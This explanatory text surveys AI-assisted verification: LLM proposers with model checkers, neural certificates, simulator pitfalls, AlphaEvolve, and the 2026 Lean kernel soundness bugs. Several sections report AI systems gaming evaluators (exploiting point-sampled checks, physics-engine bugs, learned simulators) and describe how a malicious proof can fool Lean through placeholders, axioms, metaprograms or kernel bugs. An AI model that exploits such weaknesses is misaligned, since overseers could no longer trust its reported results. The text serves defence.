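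Suppose a circuit adds three numbers in two ways. In the first step, it stores $r_1=a+b$, $r_2=c$, $r_3=a+c$ and $r_4=b$. In the second, it stores $d_1=r_1+r_2$ and $d_2=r_3+r_4$. Engineers want to prove that $d_1=d_2$ at all times.

This property has the same weakness as "$x$ is never 7" in the Dafny example. It is true in every real run, but if $r_1+r_2\ne r_3+r_4$, the next step makes $d_1$ and $d_2$ different even if they are equal now. The invariant $r_1+r_2=r_3+r_4$ rules out such states, and it always holds because both sides equal $a+b+c$.

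IC3, a standard model-checking algorithm, would have trouble finding this invariant because it builds invariants from statements about individual bits, and how many statements it needs here grows exponentially with the numbers' length in bits. A language model can read the circuit's source code and write down the equation.

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop around this idea. A language model proposes invariants, a quick search looks for runs that violate them, and IC3 and a related method try to complete the proof. If they fail, the loop sends the model the state that broke the argument. The researchers tested it on three small processors, with 76 checks that other tools hadn't solved within five hours. It proved all 43 checks for two of the processors, although one proof finished after the time limit. Its proofs about multiplication and division used simpler operations in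 place of the real ones, and it failed on the eight checks that used the real operations.

It also failed on all 33 checks for the third processor, SERV, which handles numbers one bit at a time. A single addition takes dozens of steps, so the shortest violation of a wrong invariant can be nearly 100 steps long. The quick search often couldn't cover that many steps, so the model got no feedback that its invariants were wrong.

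Zheng and colleagues note that slow proof attempts can add a lot of time to such loops. In Su and colleagues' experiments, however, the language model took longer than the checking tools on all but one of the solved checks, so a faster model would have helped more than a faster checker. Automating the whole process is harder still. Saarthi, which goes from a chip's written specification to finished proofs, completes only about 40% of the work without human help.

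### Using AI to improve the checker

A language model can also rewrite parts of the model checker itself. This is risky, because a change that makes the checker faster could also make it unsound. In *IC3-Evolve*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model edit the parts of an IC3 program that decide where to search next. They run each new version on 100 chip designs and require evidence for every answer. A report that a design is safe must come with an invariant that a separate tool can confirm, and a report of a violation must come with a trace that a simulator can replay.

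One edit would have let the program solve nine more of these designs, but its evidence failed the check. A loop that measured only the number of solved designs would have accepted the edit.

After 200 rounds, the program solved 94 of 100 designs that the researchers hadn't used during development, compared with 75 for the original. On 302 industrial problems, it solved 225, compared with 187. Part of the gain came from a better logic solver that the researchers added. With that solver alone, the original program solved 85 of the designs and 198 of the industrial problems, so the AI's edits probably account for about half of the first gain and 70% of the second.

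The tests can miss an error that affects only designs that weren't tested. Anyone using the improved program should therefore keep checking its evidence for each new answer, which takes much less work than proving the whole program correct.

### Neural networks as certificates

An invariant is a natural certificate for a safety property. For a liveness property, the certificate can be a *ranking function*, which gives each state a non-negative whole number that falls at every step until the desired event happens. The number can't fall forever, so the event must happen.

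For example, suppose a buffer fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again, and repeats. To prove that it will always become full again, we can use the number of steps until it is next full as the ranking function. The number is 13 just after the buffer starts emptying and 7 when it is empty, and it falls by one at each step.

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) train a small neural network to act as the ranking function. They first train it on random simulated runs of a chip design. A solver then searches all possible transitions for one where the network's output doesn't behave as required. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. If there is none, the property is proved. The solver only has to consider single steps, not long runs.

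The method solved 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each, while the best commercial model checker solved 156. The tasks were different-sized versions of ten designs, so the results are weaker evidence of general performance than results on 194 unrelated designs would be. The method failed on all ten versions of a display controller because the training got stuck. The commercial model checker solved all ten, and running both tools would have solved at least 192 tasks.

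The networks had only 13 neurons in their hidden layers. *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021), which used the same idea to prove that programs finish, warns that standard solvers may struggle to check larger networks.

### What a pass can miss

Model checkers have trouble with large systems because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. This is called *state explosion*. If 20 processes shared the first version of the lock, there would be $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. But if the processes are interchangeable, the checker only needs to track how many are waiting, how many are about to take the lock, and how many are printing, which leaves 231 combinations.

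This technique, *symmetry reduction*, made it feasible to check the conveyor-belt model. With five individually named black boxes, UPPAAL timed out. When Claude made the boxes interchangeable, the search took three seconds and covered 20,160 states. Other simplifications are less safe. In the traffic model, Claude shortened the road from 700 units to 120, which could hide a collision that only happens on a longer road. The researchers therefore also ran random simulations of the full-length version, which provide statistical evidence but not proof.

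Another way to limit the search is *bounded model checking*, which stops at a fixed depth. It is good at finding bugs, but a pass covers only runs up to that depth. A search limited to three steps would have passed the faulty lock, because the lock's shortest violation takes four. Bounds can also apply to the size of the input. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Kani checks a function that measures the length of a text, but only for texts stored in 32 bytes. A bounded pass is a full proof only with a separate argument that nothing new can happen beyond the bound, so the decision rule should record the bound along with the result.

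Even a complete search covers only the formal model. The repaired lock is safe if the actual code checks and takes the lock in one step. If a programmer implements these as two separate instructions, the original bug returns, but the model still passes.

Small modelling choices can also change the answer. In one of the UPPAAL sessions, Claude modelled a network in which devices send messages at scheduled times. The schedule tolerated clock errors of up to two time units when each device's clock was off by a fixed amount, but it failed even with perfect clocks when the timing of each event could vary independently. UPPAAL can't determine which version matches the real devices, so someone who knows the hardware has to decide.

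Builders can narrow the gap between the model and the system by checking the program's code directly, as Kani does, or by running the finished system and comparing its behaviour with the model. If the system does something the model doesn't allow, they need to correct the system or the model and run the checker again.

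## Testing proposals for physical systems

A simulator is the usual checker for physical systems such as robot arms. A model checker can try every state of a lock because the lock has only a few, but a robot arm has infinitely many positions and speeds, and nobody can write down exactly how a towel will crumple when the arm picks it up.

Simulation results are statistical and apply only to the simulated world. More runs make them more precise but don't show how much the real world differs from the simulation.

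### What a clean record supports

Suppose a controller fails in a share $p$ of situations, and a tester draws $n$ situations independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

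By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below about 0.1%. Showing that failures are much rarer than that takes far more testing. To show that a car has a serious failure less than once in 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one, which is a strong reason to drive most of them in simulation.

The rule of three assumes that the tester chose the controller before drawing the runs. A loop usually breaks this assumption. Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 controllers that each fail in 2% of situations, and each is tested on its own 300 runs. On average, about two will pass every run by luck, and the loop will return one of those. The rule would put its failure rate below 1%, when it is actually 2%.

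Reusing the same 300 situations is much worse, because the proposer can fix each observed failure without improving anything else. In the extreme case, a controller could memorise a response to each of the 300 situations. It would pass every test but might fail everywhere else, so the clean runs would support no bound on its failure rate.

The remedy is to keep some situations hidden from the proposer and test only the final candidate on them. If that candidate fails and goes back into the loop, the next one must be tested on new situations. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent develops algorithms for processing scientific data. After each round, the system records the score on data that the agent never sees. This exposes overfitting, but if people use those scores to choose the best round, they have selected on the hidden data and need another set to estimate the failure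 rate.

A tester who compares many finished controllers on the same runs can still get a weaker bound. For 1,000 controllers, the 3 in the rule becomes $\ln(20\times1{,}000)\approx9.9$, so 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 0.33%. This works only if nobody adjusted the controllers after seeing the results.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is the best-known loop of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

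1. Take some high-scoring programs from a database and show them to a language model.
2. Ask the model to propose changes to the code.
3. Run the new program through an evaluator that people have written, starting with cheap tests and continuing only if the results are promising.
4. Store the program with its scores and start again.

In one application, the program was a formula for assigning jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processor is half idle, the idle half goes to waste. Let $c$ and $m$ be the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use. AlphaEvolve found the score

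$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The last two terms favour machines on which the job uses both resources in equal proportion. A machine on which the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4, while one on which it would take 10% of the processor and 40% of the memory scores −4.75.

A simulator evaluated candidate formulas using historical snapshots of Google's workloads. The team then tested the chosen formula on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, before deploying it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements there confirmed the simulated results, and the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had been in use for over a year.

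An error in the simulator could have done only limited harm. The existing scheduler had already confirmed that every machine on the list could run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but not send a job to an unsuitable machine. Engineers could also read the formula, which is one reason the team preferred it to a neural network. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) similarly reports that control programs written by a language model earned a lower average reward than neural networks but were easier to interpret and more reliable on safety-critical measures.

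Novikov and colleagues used other evaluators too:

| Proposal | Evaluator during the search | Result outside the search |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications | running time on real AI chips | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Faster code for part of a language model | running time, and agreement with the old code on random inputs | 32% faster; experts confirmed it was correct for all inputs |
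| Simpler arithmetic circuit for a chip | circuit area and power | chip designers confirmed it was correct, but other design tools found the same saving |

The first evaluator used real hardware, so there was no gap between simulation and reality. Half of the matrix sizes were still held back for testing, because the rule might have worked well only on the sizes used in the search.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported two results that involve physics. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that calculates how power should flow through an electricity grid, raising the share of problems for which the network found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. This result applies to a mathematical model of a grid, and running an actual grid would need separate evidence. AlphaEvolve also proposed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, which allowed researchers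 to simulate complex molecules on Willow, Google's quantum processor.

### From simulation to robots and roads

In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent develops skills for a two-armed robot. The agent builds a rough simulation from a picture of the workspace and writes a library of functions for seeing and moving. It then invents tasks that expose the library's weaknesses and writes a success test for each. So at this stage the proposer writes part of its own specification, and only the real robot provides an independent check.

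The agent gets five real trials per task, which take about ten minutes. After each trial, it replays the same program in the simulator and corrects the simulator until the relevant behaviour matches the real trial. It then tries several repairs to the program in simulation and chooses one for the next trial. In the final test on the robot, the programs succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts at putting away plates, 8 of 10 at folding a towel and 8 of 10 at scanning barcodes. The best of four other methods succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts across the three tasks.

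The real trials mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues also used a second, independently written simulator as a stand-in for the robot. On barcode scanning, the library that had scored well in the first simulator almost never succeeded when the agent first tried it in the second. Success rose sharply after one trial and one repair, and eventually averaged 85%.

Ten successes out of ten is also a small sample. Solving $(1-p)^{10}=0.05$ gives a failure rate of 26%, so a robot that drops plates one time in four could still have this record. That failure rate may be acceptable in a laboratory where a person resets the scene, but not in an unattended kitchen.

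Propose-verify-decide loops for driving also show large gains in simulation. *EvoAD* (2026) describes a system that reviews its planned routes with a learned model of traffic and uses past feedback to improve them. Over five rounds, its score on a standard driving benchmark rose to 93.4, from 88.3 for the planner it started with. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a car would crash on real roads.

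The self-driving company Waabi defines a simulator's realism by whether the driving system acts in simulation as it does on the road in exactly the same situation, regardless of how lifelike the images look. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% in the company's own paired tests. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Axios that its simulator was the most realistic to date on internal benchmarks. It also cited its record over 127 million miles, with a tenth as many serious crashes as human drivers.

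That record is strong evidence about the cars, but it doesn't measure how well the simulator predicts their behaviour. An average of 99.7% also doesn't show where the mismatches occur. They may be concentrated in near-collisions, where testers most need the simulator to be accurate. Waymo (2026) uses its simulator to generate rare situations like these, which have the fewest real recordings for comparison.

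### Proposals that exploit the simulator's mistakes

A search for high scores tends to find the places where a simulator overestimates performance. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt a simulator for a four-legged robot by training neural networks on 10,000 rows of recorded motion. The networks predicted other recordings accurately. The researchers then trained walking controllers inside the learned simulators, where at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When they tested the controllers in physics, outside the learned simulators, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

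The 512 episodes would have supported a failure rate below about 1% if they had been a fair sample of the physical world, but the networks had learned from recordings that contained no falls. Training also pushed the controllers' simulated states and commands away from the recorded data, to 6.6 to 7.9 times the distance of a working controller's. A builder can measure this distance without risking a robot, and should distrust a good score from a candidate that has moved so far from the data.

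Agents can also exploit a conventional physics engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which two teams of AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders built forts from blocks and walls, and the seekers eventually learned to exploit a bug in the simulated physics that let them "surf" on boxes to get past the forts. The developers had already fixed an earlier bug, but the agents found new ones.

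The same thing happens with mathematical evaluators. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited checks that tested a condition only at separate points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function $1-4\sin^2(\pi x)$ equals 1 at every whole number and −3 halfway between them, so it would pass. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports apparently perfect AlphaEvolve scores that came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

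Simulators can also reject good proposals. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes cases where a robot puts an object in the right place and the simulator then throws it out. In one run, a can in a basket accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one time step, although the robot wasn't touching it. The researchers' tool replays such episodes exactly and then changes one simulation setting. If a small numerical change keeps the can in the basket, the builder should repair the simulator before asking for a better controller.

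### Proving that a spring comes to rest

Some physical questions have a provable answer. Consider a weight on a spring with friction. Let $x_1$ be its distance from the resting point and $x_2$ its velocity, and choose units so that

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1-x_2,$$

where a dot means the rate of change. To prove that the weight always comes to rest, a proposer can supply a *Lyapunov function* $V$. This acts like a measure of energy. It is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and falls all the time until the weight is at rest.

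The proposer first tries $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V=2x_1\dot x_1+2x_2\dot x_2=2x_1x_2+2x_2(-x_1-x_2)=-2x_2^2.$$

At $(1,0)$, where the weight has been pulled aside but isn't yet moving, $\dot V=0$. The function isn't decreasing there, so the checker rejects it and returns $(1,0)$ as a counterexample. The spring may still be stable, but the proposed function doesn't prove it.

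The next proposal is $V=3x_1^2+2x_1x_2+2x_2^2$. It equals $2x_1^2+(x_1+x_2)^2+x_2^2$, so it is positive except at rest, and its rate of change is

$$\dot V=(6x_1+2x_2)x_2+(2x_1+4x_2)(-x_1-x_2)=-2x_1^2-2x_2^2,$$

which is negative except at rest. A tester could simulate 3,000 starting positions and conclude that the weight probably comes to rest from at least 99.9% of them. These few lines of algebra cover every starting position, with no time limit.

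The same function can prove safety. If the weight starts at rest at $x_1=1$, then $V=3$, and $V$ can only fall. Whatever the velocity, $V$ is at least $2.5x_1^2$, so it would have to be above 3.02 for the weight to reach 1.1. The weight therefore can't hit a wall at 1.1. A function used like this is called a *barrier certificate*, because it separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and shows that the system can never cross from the first to the second. It does the same job as an invariant in a computer program.

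Like a simulation, the proof depends on the equations, but here we can calculate how much the friction can vary with the proof still holding. If friction has strength $d$ instead of 1, $V$ still falls for any $d$ between about 0.53 and 9.4. The proof therefore applies to a real spring if measurements place its friction safely inside that range and the other parts of the equations hold.

### Neural networks that propose certificates

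Finding $V$ by hand is much harder when the equations are nonlinear, and no general method exists. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to propose $V$, in the same kind of train-and-check loop that produced ranking functions for chip designs. The network's output must be positive, and must fall as the system moves, everywhere in a region except at the resting point. The solver Z3 searches the region for a state that breaks either condition, and the loop adds each state it finds to the training sample, along with 20 random points near it.

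For one system with two variables, the third network passed after two counterexamples. The four systems in the study had two or three variables, and the loop took between 0.3 and 33 seconds on each. Larger regions took much longer, even with two variables. A network with two neurons took 0.06 seconds for a region of radius 10 and 48 seconds for radius 200, and the loop timed out at radius 500. Every network with two hidden layers timed out at radius 200 and above.

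Some newer checkers divide the region into boxes and calculate a bound on the network's output over each. If a bound isn't tight enough, they split the box and try again. With ten slices per variable, a system with three variables needs 1,000 boxes, and a drone described by 12 variables could need a trillion. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports much faster checking on graphics processors, with tests on six systems, but notes that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of variables. How many variables the method can handle also depends on the region, the equations and the network. It will probably work for compact models but not for a whole robot with cameras.

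The loop can also design the controller. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), neural networks provide both a controller and the function used to prove that the controller is stable. Training the two together helps because a controller that works well may still be hard to verify, and the loop can change it into one that is easier to verify.

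One way to verify a larger system is to check its parts separately. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives each member of a group, such as a car in a convoy, its own Lyapunov function, with limits on how strongly its neighbours can disturb it. If every member passes its check, the whole group is stable, so the checker never has to process all the variables at once.

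Certificates can also allow for chance. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train networks to serve as certificates that a system reaches its goal and avoids danger with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a function is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, is at least 100 in every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches its goal. The probability that its value ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so the system avoids danger with probability at least 99%. Unlike the rule of three, this method involves no sampling, but it needs a correct description of the randomness. Žikelić (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, combines such guarantees for longer tasks. If a task has three consecutive stages, each with a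 99% guarantee, the guarantee for the whole task is about 97%.

### When to simulate and when to prove

Proof is worth the effort when a failure would be disastrous, a few equations describe the relevant physics well, and people can state the danger precisely. Keeping a weight away from a wall is an example. Simulation is the better choice when the outcome depends on camera images, crumpled cloth or people's behaviour, and when a mistake is easy to detect and reverse, as with Google's scheduling formula.

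Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain why it is hard to verify how a car will behave in traffic. A proof needs a model of the environment, and for a car in rush hour it may be impossible to list all the variables that matter. To be cautious, engineers can let the modelled pedestrians and drivers do anything, but the checker will then report many failures that could never happen.

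Many systems need both simulation and proof. A builder can use simulation to find a controller that drives well, and prove that a simple speed limiter always leaves enough room to brake. The proof covers the limiter under stated assumptions about the brakes and the road, but the builder must still estimate statistically how well the controller drives.

Both methods rely on a *world model*, a description of the environment that can be wrong. Seshia and colleagues recommend working out which assumptions a proof needs and choosing ones that the system can monitor while it runs. For the spring, that would mean measuring the friction and raising an alarm if it approached 0.53. The decision rule has to specify what the system does after an alarm, such as handing over to a backup controller.

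Before deployment, the basic test of a simulator is to record a real run, give the simulator the same starting state and commands, and compare the results. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent does this automatically. It repeatedly adjusts quantities such as mass and friction to bring the simulated motion closer to the recorded motion. The recordings used for these adjustments can't also show that the simulator is accurate, just as a controller can't be judged on the runs used to tune it. Builders should keep other recordings hidden from the agent for the final comparison.

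Those recordings need to include failures. The walking simulators looked accurate partly because nobody had tested them on falls. If real failures are too dangerous to record, a builder can provoke mild ones, for example by letting a robot slip while a harness holds it. It also helps to measure the simulator's accuracy near the system's limits separately from its accuracy in ordinary operation, so that thousands of easy matches don't hide a few serious mismatches.

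The most informative real trials use the candidates that the loop has selected, because these are the most likely to have passed because of an error in the simulator. The builder should write down the simulator's prediction before each trial and start with trials in which a wrong prediction would do little damage. If a prediction is wrong and the builder corrects the simulator, the builder must retest the candidates that passed the old version.

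## Making sure the checker cannot be fooled

A proof assistant doesn't need a model of the physical world, so it avoids the mistakes that make simulators unreliable. But it can still let a false result pass if it has a bug or if people use it carelessly. A proposer that generates millions of candidates may hit a weakness by accident, and a capable one could look for weaknesses on purpose.

Lean's reference manual separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classifies AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Users should therefore choose checks that would still work if the proof were an attack, whether or not it is one.

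### How a false result can pass

The simplest way to fool a proof checker is to use a placeholder in place of a proof. Suppose a theorem follows from a lemma, and the lemma's only proof is the placeholder `sorry`. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside the theorem because it does follow from the lemma. The command that prints a theorem's axioms exposes the gap because it traces every lemma the theorem depends on.

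The same command reveals any axiom the proposer has added. Some extra axioms have an innocent explanation. For example, Lean can settle a long calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result, which is much faster than doing the calculation in the kernel. In versions up to 4.28.0, such a proof depends on the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. The user then has to trust the compiler too, and separate checkers can't recheck the proof because they don't have access to the compiler.

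A Lean file can also contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean is compiling the file. They are normally used to automate proofs, but a malicious metaprogram could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, or change how Lean reads the notation in a theorem. A tool called lean4checker catches unchecked theorems by sending all the stored proofs through the kernel again. This check is reliable only if the stored files are well formed and no code has already taken over the machine.

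For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a stricter tool called comparator:

1. A person writes the theorem's statement in a *challenge file*, without a proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that keeps the proof's code away from the rest of the machine.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run any code.
4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the exported theorem with the challenge file. It also checks the proof's axioms against a list of permitted ones, which the user sets in a configuration file described on Reservoir, Lean's package index.
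5. It sends the exported proof through the kernel.

The challenge file protects against tricks with notation because the person writes it without loading any of the proposer's code, but it can't help if that person writes the wrong statement.

None of this helps if the kernel itself accepts a wrong step. The defence against kernel bugs is to check the same exported proof with other, separately written kernels.

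### The bugs people found in 2026

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether proof assistants would accept a proof of falsehood, from which any statement can be proved. The search found seven such proofs in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) and none in Lean's official kernel, which is some evidence in Lean's favour but does not guarantee that its kernel is sound.

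On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Such an attacker already had easier ways to cheat, and the bug didn't affect people who used comparator.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on another bug. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

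*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof worked because of two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version missed a different kind of error. The proof used an invalid expression that the old nanoda accepted and placed it where the official kernel didn't check. Bailey's project had fixed the nanoda bug a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

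Checking for placeholders and added axioms wouldn't have exposed this proof. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean reported no axioms behind it (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could exploit the kernel bug even against comparator. People had reason to look closely at this proof because a disproof of Collatz would be sensational. A false lemma among the 29,511 theorems of the Fermat proof would have attracted much less attention.

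Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood on 28 July and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms so that nobody could write such a proof. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass Lean's normal input and write the compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad proof however it arrives, just as the loop has to work with any proposer.

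Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel for more bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, classes three of these as fixes for soundness bugs and one as a fix for a possible soundness bug. One of the bugs could have fooled comparator if it used only the official kernel. Nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam found.

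The bug hunt continued, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. On 14 September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported fixes for three soundness issues that people had found by using AI to attack the kernel.

Lean can also display a false proof as checked even when the kernel's logic is not at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 putting blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a bug in a low-level function for cutting up text. The security company found the bug while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. Builders therefore have to protect the software around the kernel too.

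### Whether AI agents exploit these bugs unasked

After the Collatz episode, de Moura warned that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted by Brossard). Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, was more reassuring. In December, he reported in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts in which someone made the agent look sneaky.

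Both can be right, because de Moura describes what models can do and Breitner describes what they have done unasked. The 2026 bugs strongly support de Moura, since AI helped find most of them. Breitner's report is useful, but it doesn't show how often models cheat, because it doesn't include how many agents Breitner watched or how closely. Successful cheating would also be hard to see, since a proof that exploits an unknown bug looks like any other proof that passes. Models may also behave differently after training that rewards them for passing, which the next section covers.

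The checks that stop a deliberate attack also stop a proof that triggers the same bug by accident, so a builder can use them without first settling whether the bug was triggered on purpose. They are now quick enough to run on every important result.

### Why two checkers can fail together

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in a million invalid proofs. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. This calculation may be reasonable for proofs with random errors, but it fails when a proposer knows a bug in each checker and can build a proof that exploits both. The Collatz disproof got through this way, even though the two bugs were unrelated.

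Checkers can also share a bug. Mario Carneiro wrote the kernel lean4lean in Lean, while the official kernel is in C++. But lean4lean copies the official kernel's treatment of data types, so it had the same bug. Checkers with no common code still implement the same logic, and an inconsistency in that logic would affect them all. If they read the same exported file, they also depend on the tool that wrote it.

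Paulson (2026), the creator of Isabelle, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that rechecking adds much. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Storing whole proofs so that others can recheck them also uses a lot of memory, and Paulson suggests that this backup may not work when it is needed.

Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for many kinds of data types, including *nested* ones, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested types. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants construct such types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

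De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. Selsam's search supports this, since nanoda would have rejected a proof that relied on any of the bugs the search found. The search doesn't contradict Paulson's observation, because nobody had published a false proof that used those bugs. The lesson is to keep every checker up to date. The version of nanoda that accepted the Collatz disproof was only a week old.

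Lean's developers are also doing some of what Paulson recommends. They have started to simplify the kernel's logic, and Breitner has written a tool that constructs any of Lean's data types from five basic ones and proves that the construction behaves correctly. The Lean Kernel Arena, where developers test checkers against known exploits, now has 36 of them. Running more checkers makes an attacker's job harder, because a false proof has to get past all of them.

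### A kernel with a proof of its own

A proof about the kernel can rule out a whole class of bugs, whereas finding and fixing bugs can't show that none remain. Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean. After the Collatz episode, Breitner wanted a result sooner.

On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. This *verifying* checker wouldn't need a general proof that it was correct, because it would produce evidence for each theorem it accepted. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical.

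The checker that succeeded, con-leche, is *verified*, meaning that a single proof covers everything it will ever accept. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

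The proof connects Lean's logic to set theory. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an element of that type. The mathematical model behind con-leche interprets types as sets, so that if $e$ is a proof of $t$, the set for $t$ has a member:

$$[e]\in[t].$$

The statement "false" becomes the empty set, which has no members, so no proof of it can exist. Con-leche's theorem is that everything it accepts has a model of this kind. It therefore can't accept a proof of "false", provided several other things are right.

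One is the consistency of the set theory. Because of Gödel's theorem, a proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something beyond that logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites a known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that the ordinary axioms can't prove they exist. Any proof that all of Lean's logic is consistent must assume at least this much. Many mathematicians are comfortable with this assumption, but a Lean proof doesn't by itself show that a theorem follows from the ordinary axioms alone.

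Another assumption is that the official Lean kernel was right to accept con-leche's proof. This is somewhat circular, since people want con-leche partly because they don't fully trust the official kernel. But a kernel bug would matter only if this proof triggered it, and anyone can recheck the proof with nanoda or another separate kernel.

The proof also doesn't cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A bug in Lean's compiler or its code for handling large numbers could make con-leche return the wrong answer even though its algorithm is correct. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bug. Con-leche's proof also doesn't cover whether the theorem's statement captures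 what people meant.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. The option `--paranoid` adds nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. De Moura warns that this approach doesn't scale to the largest new projects. One already has over 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. Rechecking those will require tools that check only what has changed.

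### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The hypothesis is one of the most famous problems in mathematics and concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it:

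$$\forall s\in\mathbb{C},\quad \bigl(\zeta(s)=0,\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\; s\ne 1\bigr)\;\rightarrow\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

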